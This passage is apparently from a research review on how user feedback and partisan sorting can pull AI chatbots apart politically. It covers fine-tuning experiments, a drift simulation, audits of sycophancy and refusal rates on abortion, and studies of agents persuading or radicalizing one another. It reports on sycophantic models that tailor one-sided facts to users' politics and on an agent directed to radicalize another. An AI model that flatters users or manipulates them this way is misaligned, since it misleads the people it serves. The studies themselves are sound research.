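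*Persuasion with Large Language Models*, by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, describes an experiment by Coppolillo and colleagues that used data from the Brexit referendum. Models trained to maximise engagement within polarized communities adapted their posts to the dominant sentiment of the network. This suggests that a model moves towards whatever its audience already feels. The same training could therefore take a model far from the national middle in a network of committed Leave or Remain supporters, but might make it more moderate in a mixed network.

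A direct test would let a model choose which policies to propose as well as how to word them. Researchers could rewrite all the proposals in the same neutral tone and show them to real people whose views they had already measured. They could then train separate copies of the model on majority choices, on a reward fitted to pooled choices, and on the number of reactions, and measure how far each copy's policies moved from the audience's median view. Comparing these copies with others trained on randomly chosen proposals would show how much of the movement came from the audience.

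## Would competing AI systems move apart politically?

Competing AI systems could move apart politically if people with different politics choose different systems and each system learns from its own users. Experiments support both steps, but nobody has yet observed the whole process in systems that the public uses. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) call it a "centrifugal alignment spiral" in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*. This process differs from the training in *Moloch's Bargain*, where every model faced the same audience.

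Suppose two chatbots start out almost identical, but one seems slightly more conservative. A few more Republicans choose it and rate its answers, and the company trains it on those ratings. Its answers become a little more conservative, which attracts more Republicans and sends some Democrats to the other chatbot. The gap between the chatbots can grow without any user changing their mind, as the gap between parties can when voters sort themselves.

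### Choosing an AI by party

The evidence that party affects people's choice of AI comes mainly from a companion experiment led by Michael Heseltine. In it, 1,884 Americans evaluated answers from four AI systems and later picked one to use in a task that rewarded accuracy with money. Grok attracted a larger share of Republicans than of Democrats, while Claude attracted a larger share of Democrats. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the initial task and 19.9 points in the later one, so paying for accuracy did not remove it.

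People also tended to return to a model they had previously preferred. The return rate was 71 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random choice among four systems. The figures Törnberg and colleagues give imply rates of about 77 per cent for participants who saw brand names and about 65 per cent for those who saw neutral labels. Brand loyalty therefore explains some of the repeat choices, but people may also return to a system because it gave good answers.

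Partisans sort themselves more sharply when the political difference is obvious. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), participants could choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking bot. The left-leaning one attracted 88.8 per cent of liberals, and the right-leaning one attracted 64.2 per cent of conservatives. But 75.4 per cent of moderates also chose the left-leaning bot. If that bot learned from its users, the moderates' feedback would pull it back towards the centre.

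The systems on the market already differ somewhat. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) found that liberals approved of the default answers more than conservatives did for every model tested except Grok. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* tested seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed much as politics in Washington shifted, though newer chatbots on conservative social media sites were starting to divide the market. A system's reputation can matter as well as its answers. *@Grok Is This True?* found that when people knew which model had written a fact-check, their responses split by party for Grok but not for its competitor Perplexity.

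### Training copies of a model on opposite audiences

To test whether different audiences make models diverge politically, Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical models on feedback from simulated Democrats and Republicans. One model in each pair had an audience of 90 per cent Democrats and 10 per cent Republicans, and the other had the reverse. They used 500 questions from Pew Research Center surveys on which the parties disagreed most. The model drafted eight answers to each question. Each of 50 simulated users preferred a draft that chose the option most popular in their party and rejected one that chose the least popular. Training then made the preferred drafts more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

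The researchers tested both copies of each model on 160 new questions that also divided the parties. Across five runs of each model, the two copies gave different answers to an average of 40.9 per cent of the questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20.6 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1 per cent for Mistral-7B. In all 15 runs, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, relatively more popular with Democrats.

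Some of what the models learned carried over to other subjects. When the researchers removed an area from training, such as foreign or economic policy, the Qwen copies still differed on about 40 per cent of questions in that area. Mistral's political differences carried over mainly to economic policy and welfare, and GPT-OSS's differences were inconsistent.

These figures probably overstate what would happen today, because a 90/10 split is far more extreme than anything in the experiment on people's choices. If equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans chose between two systems with a 19.9-point gap, each system's audience would be split about 60/40. Törnberg and colleagues describe their split as a stress test and don't present it as an estimate of the current market.

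The simulated users were also more uniform than real ones. If 55 per cent of Democrats favour one option and 45 per cent another, every simulated Democrat prefers the first, so the model's training doesn't reflect the party's near-even split. The copies also diverged less with gentler training, differing on only 3.1 per cent of questions for Qwen and 3.8 per cent for Mistral.

A company can also weaken the effect by pooling feedback. In a separate experiment with a smaller Qwen model, the researchers replaced part of each copy's feedback with feedback from the whole population.

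| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions on which the copies differed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

Even with full pooling, the copies differed on 3.8 per cent of questions because of chance in sampling and training. The researchers ran each condition only once, except that the condition with 20 simulated users per question and no pooling also appeared in another part of the study, where the copies differed on 26.9 per cent of questions instead of 31.9. Results can therefore vary by 5 points between runs, much less than the 28-point drop from pooling. The evidence that differences accumulate as more users give feedback is weaker. The share of questions on which the copies differed rose from 20.6 to 32.9 per cent as the number of users per question went from 10 to 50, but in steps of about 6 points, which is close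 to the difference between runs.

### When small differences grow

Törnberg and colleagues used a simulation to study what happens when users' choices and the models' learning affect each other repeatedly. It has 5,000 users and four AI models on a line from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Half the users cluster around −0.4 and half around +0.4. In each round, every user chooses a model, with closer ones more likely, and each model then moves towards the average view of its own users:

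*new position = old position + η × (audience average − old position) − λ × old position*

In the paper's symbols, this is

*z(t+1) = z(t) + η[f̄(t) − z(t)] − λz(t)*

where *z* is the model's position and *f̄* is the average feedback from its users. The number η sets how strongly the model responds to its users, and λ sets how strongly the developer pulls it back to a neutral position at 0. In the main simulation, η is 0.05 and λ is 0.01.

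A model moves outward only if its users are, on average, far enough beyond it to overcome the developer's pull. With these values, a model at 0.06 moves further right if its users average more than 0.072. If λ is 0.05, its users must average more than 0.12.

Whether the audience is that far out depends on how much users care about political fit, which the simulation represents with a number called α. If the four models are evenly spread around the centre and α is 4, a model at 0.06 attracts users whose average position is about 0.10, so it moves outward. If α is 2, their average position is only about 0.05, so the model moves back towards the centre.

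The experiment on people's choices does not settle which value of α is realistic. A given gap between the parties could mean that people care a lot about a small political difference or only a little about a large one. α could be anywhere from about 1 to 4, depending on how large a difference participants perceived and which of the two gaps is used. The main simulation uses 4, near the top of this range. Users' tendency to return to the same model also helps differences grow and can decide the outcome in borderline cases.

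When differences do grow, their direction depends on where the models started. In the main simulation, initial and final positions had a correlation of 0.974, so a model that began slightly to the left of its rivals usually stayed to their left. The gap almost disappeared when users chose models as before but their feedback was shuffled among the models. Users' choices therefore drive the models apart only if each model learns from its own audience.

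Nobody has tested whether people would notice the differences between the trained copies and choose between them accordingly. Törnberg and colleagues suggest doing this by letting people choose between the copies without knowing how the researchers trained them.

The simulation also leaves out the companies' interests. Its models follow their existing users, and no company adjusts its model to win new ones, whereas the shops in Hotelling's theory compete for new customers. A company that saw half the country leaving might pool its feedback or move its model back towards the centre, but one with a small, loyal audience might be happy to let its model drift.

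### Why a model stops at its audience's average

Models can move apart without becoming more extreme than the people who use them. Under the simulation's update rule, a model stops moving when the pull of its users equals the pull of the developer. This happens at

*position = η / (η + λ) × audience average*

which is five-sixths of the audience average in the main simulation. If a model's users all come from the right-leaning group and average 0.4, it settles at about 0.33. That is further from the middle of the whole population than where it started, so the model has become more extreme in that sense. But it is still more moderate than its typical user. Two such models, one on each side, would be 0.67 apart, while the two groups of users are 0.8 apart.

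The fine-tuning experiments cannot show whether the models went further than this, because they measured which party liked an answer more, not how far the answer was from the centre. An answer can be much more popular with Democrats than with Republicans and still be moderate.

Finer sorting of users could move a model further from the center. If one system attracted only users who average 0.7, it would settle at 0.58, well beyond the average person on the right. To go past its audience's average, a model would need a different kind of feedback or a different audience. For example, the most committed users might give more of the feedback. Suppose 80 of a model's users are at 0.3 and 20 are at 0.8, for an average of 0.4. If the 20 rate answers five times as often as the others, the average position, weighted by number of ratings, is about 0.58. A model could also pass its audience's average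 if users preferred answers more extreme than their own views.

The simulation keeps users' views fixed, but users could also become more extreme by talking to an agreeable AI. If they did, the AI would then shift to match them, and the process could repeat.

### One system that agrees with everyone

A company can please people with different politics without picking a side. Hotelling's shop could stand in only one place on the street, but an AI system can give each user a different answer. A system that tends to agree with or flatter its users is called sycophantic. If one such system agreed with everybody, people would have less reason to choose among systems by party, although they would still get different answers.

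Törnberg and colleagues trained models on balanced feedback that stated each user's party. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about 19 to 24 per cent of new questions, compared with 3 to 4 per cent for Qwen. When copies of each model had separate audiences, Mistral's copies had diverged least and Qwen's most. This hints that models may adapt either to a whole audience or to individual users, but the evidence comes from one training run per model.

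Models already adapt to users' politics. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that a user's stated ideology affected answers more than any other biographical detail in every model it analysed. This adaptation also makes a model's own politics harder to measure. Törnberg and Schimmel's *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that standard tests partly measure how models adjust their answers to the kind of person who seems to be asking.

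Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, tested this in longer conversations, using 7,500 scripted chats with six systems on five topics. In most of them, the user revealed a randomly assigned view through ordinary conversation, asked a direct question and then pressed twice for an answer. Two AI judges scored each answer that took a position. On abortion, where the scale ran from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), the systems behaved very differently from one another.

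| System | Abortion answers refused | Average position, from the lowest-scoring group of users to the highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Mostly moderate |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None |

GPT-5.5 answered nearly everyone and gave liberals more liberal answers, but gave strongly conservative users roughly balanced ones. DeepSeek rarely answered strongly conservative users, but when it did, it took a position close to a total ban. Claude took a position in 35 per cent of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3 per cent of its answers to everyone else. If refusals count as neutral, most of these systems look moderate on average, which hides how differently they treat users.

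The systems did not always mirror users. Every system condemned Nazism, even to a user who sympathised with it. On climate change, four systems kept to the scientific consensus whatever the user believed. Gemma refused to answer about half of the sceptics' questions, and Grok took the sceptics' side outright in about a quarter of its answers to them. All six systems tended to agree with users about pineapple on pizza, so they were able to mirror people. Their restraint on politics therefore seems to come from how developers trained or instructed them.

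That restraint can change quickly. In February 2026, Timoneda ran the same abortion script on Grok 3. The model refused most users but accommodated both sides when it answered, scoring 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. By July, Grok 4.3 still accommodated conservatives but no longer accommodated liberals. With refusals counted as neutral, the average score moved only from 5.10 to 4.72. The audit cannot show whether xAI, Grok's developer, intended the change or whether user feedback contributed to it.

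Some evidence suggests that user feedback can make a system more sycophantic. According to *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable update to its chatbot and said it would rely less on short-term feedback.

### Whether agreeable AI makes people more extreme

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether agreeable AI makes people's views more extreme, partly because they compare it with different things. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots did the opposite. The sycophantic chatbots affected attitudes by presenting one-sided facts, but people enjoyed the conversations because the chatbots validated them. Participants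 also preferred the sycophantic chatbots and considered them unbiased.

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) likewise found that facts mattered more than tone. In its experiment on ranked-choice voting, biased information strongly affected attitudes, and flattery had a smaller, separate effect. A congenial AI may therefore pose more risk by leaving out facts than by complimenting users.

The chatbots in these experiments followed special instructions, so ordinary ones may have less effect. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) note in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that the research on four political topics found no effect from standard models. In their own experiment, 1,500 people faced decisions such as how much of $3 to give a stranger or how to invest money. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot for a few minutes, or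 talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet it narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap less, but it did not make people diverge compared with those who had no chat. However, 82.3 per cent of the 249 researchers surveyed had predicted that AI advice would push people apart.

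Conlon and Schwardmann think this happened because users learned something from the chatbot and discounted its flattery. Even a biased adviser may mention a fact the user had overlooked. But most of their tasks had little to do with party politics, and people may be less willing to reconsider their views on abortion than on a savings account. One short conversation also cannot show the effect of talking to the same agreeable system every day.

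Users in the study found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and they were somewhat less willing to use it again. This can be consistent with the finding that people prefer sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones, because people may dislike both being challenged and being flattered more than usual. If so, a company competing for users has a reason to keep its system from disagreeing with them, but little reason to keep making it more sycophantic.

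Agreement may affect feelings about the parties more than policy positions. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans talk to a chatbot that posed as a supporter of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue. Compared with an own-party chatbot that agreed, an other-party chatbot that agreed reduced affective polarization by 5.3 points, from an average of 47.5, and an own-party chatbot that disagreed reduced it by 3.1 points. Participants' positions did not detectably change, and the effects on affective polarization had disappeared about a month later. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the experiment cannot show whether the own-party chatbot that agreed made anyone more polarized.

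*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) examined comments on one platform before and after ChatGPT's release. Liberal users' comments moved further left and conservative users' comments further right, while hostility fell. The ideological shift came mainly from less active users, whose comments also showed the strongest signs of AI assistance. This suggests that AI can help people express more partisan positions in politer language. It does not show that users' views changed, since a chatbot may have stated the same views more forcefully.

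### When AI agents influence each other

AI agents can also be an audience for one another. So far, researchers have mainly studied how agents persuade each other. This differs from competing for approval, because an agent can change its mind after reading a message without rewarding the agent that wrote it. In the experiments below, no agent learned to take a position because others had approved of it.

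El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, simulated about 10,000 groups of agents, typically 32 to a group. Some groups discussed mathematics problems, and others discussed political statements, with each agent playing a person with a given background. Over eight rounds, the agents exchanged messages with others labelled friendly or unfriendly and then answered the question again. They usually began with weak opinions and became more committed. Groups moved towards consensus more often than they remained split into opposing camps, and on political statements they often drifted to the right.

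"Conviction" here means consistency, not extremity. The researchers asked each agent the same yes-or-no question five times and averaged the answers. An agent that agrees with a statement all five times is more consistent than one that agrees three times, but its position is no further from the centre.

A few agents with fixed extreme views can shift a group. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, placed five such agents among 99 ordinary ones in a simulated congressional election. The group's average moved towards the extremists by 2.8 to 2.9 points on a seven-point scale with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus, and by 0.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average includes the extremists, but they can account for at most 0.3 points of the change. The comparison is with the same group before it interacted, so some of the movement might have happened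 without the extremists.

Agents can also make each other more extreme when researchers tell them to try. In Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues' *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026), one agent tried to radicalize another over 30 turns, using 3,309 personas based on survey respondents. It was more successful when it reinforced a belief the other agent already considered important than when it promoted one the agent considered unimportant. The targets became more willing to give money and time to the belief, and more accepting of violence. Many of the beliefs were harmless, such as the idea that retirement improves people's lives, and all the agents used the same small Llama model. An agent seeking approval might discover that reinforcing beliefs helps it win approval, but in this experiment the researchers gave the agent the goal of radicalizing its target from the start.
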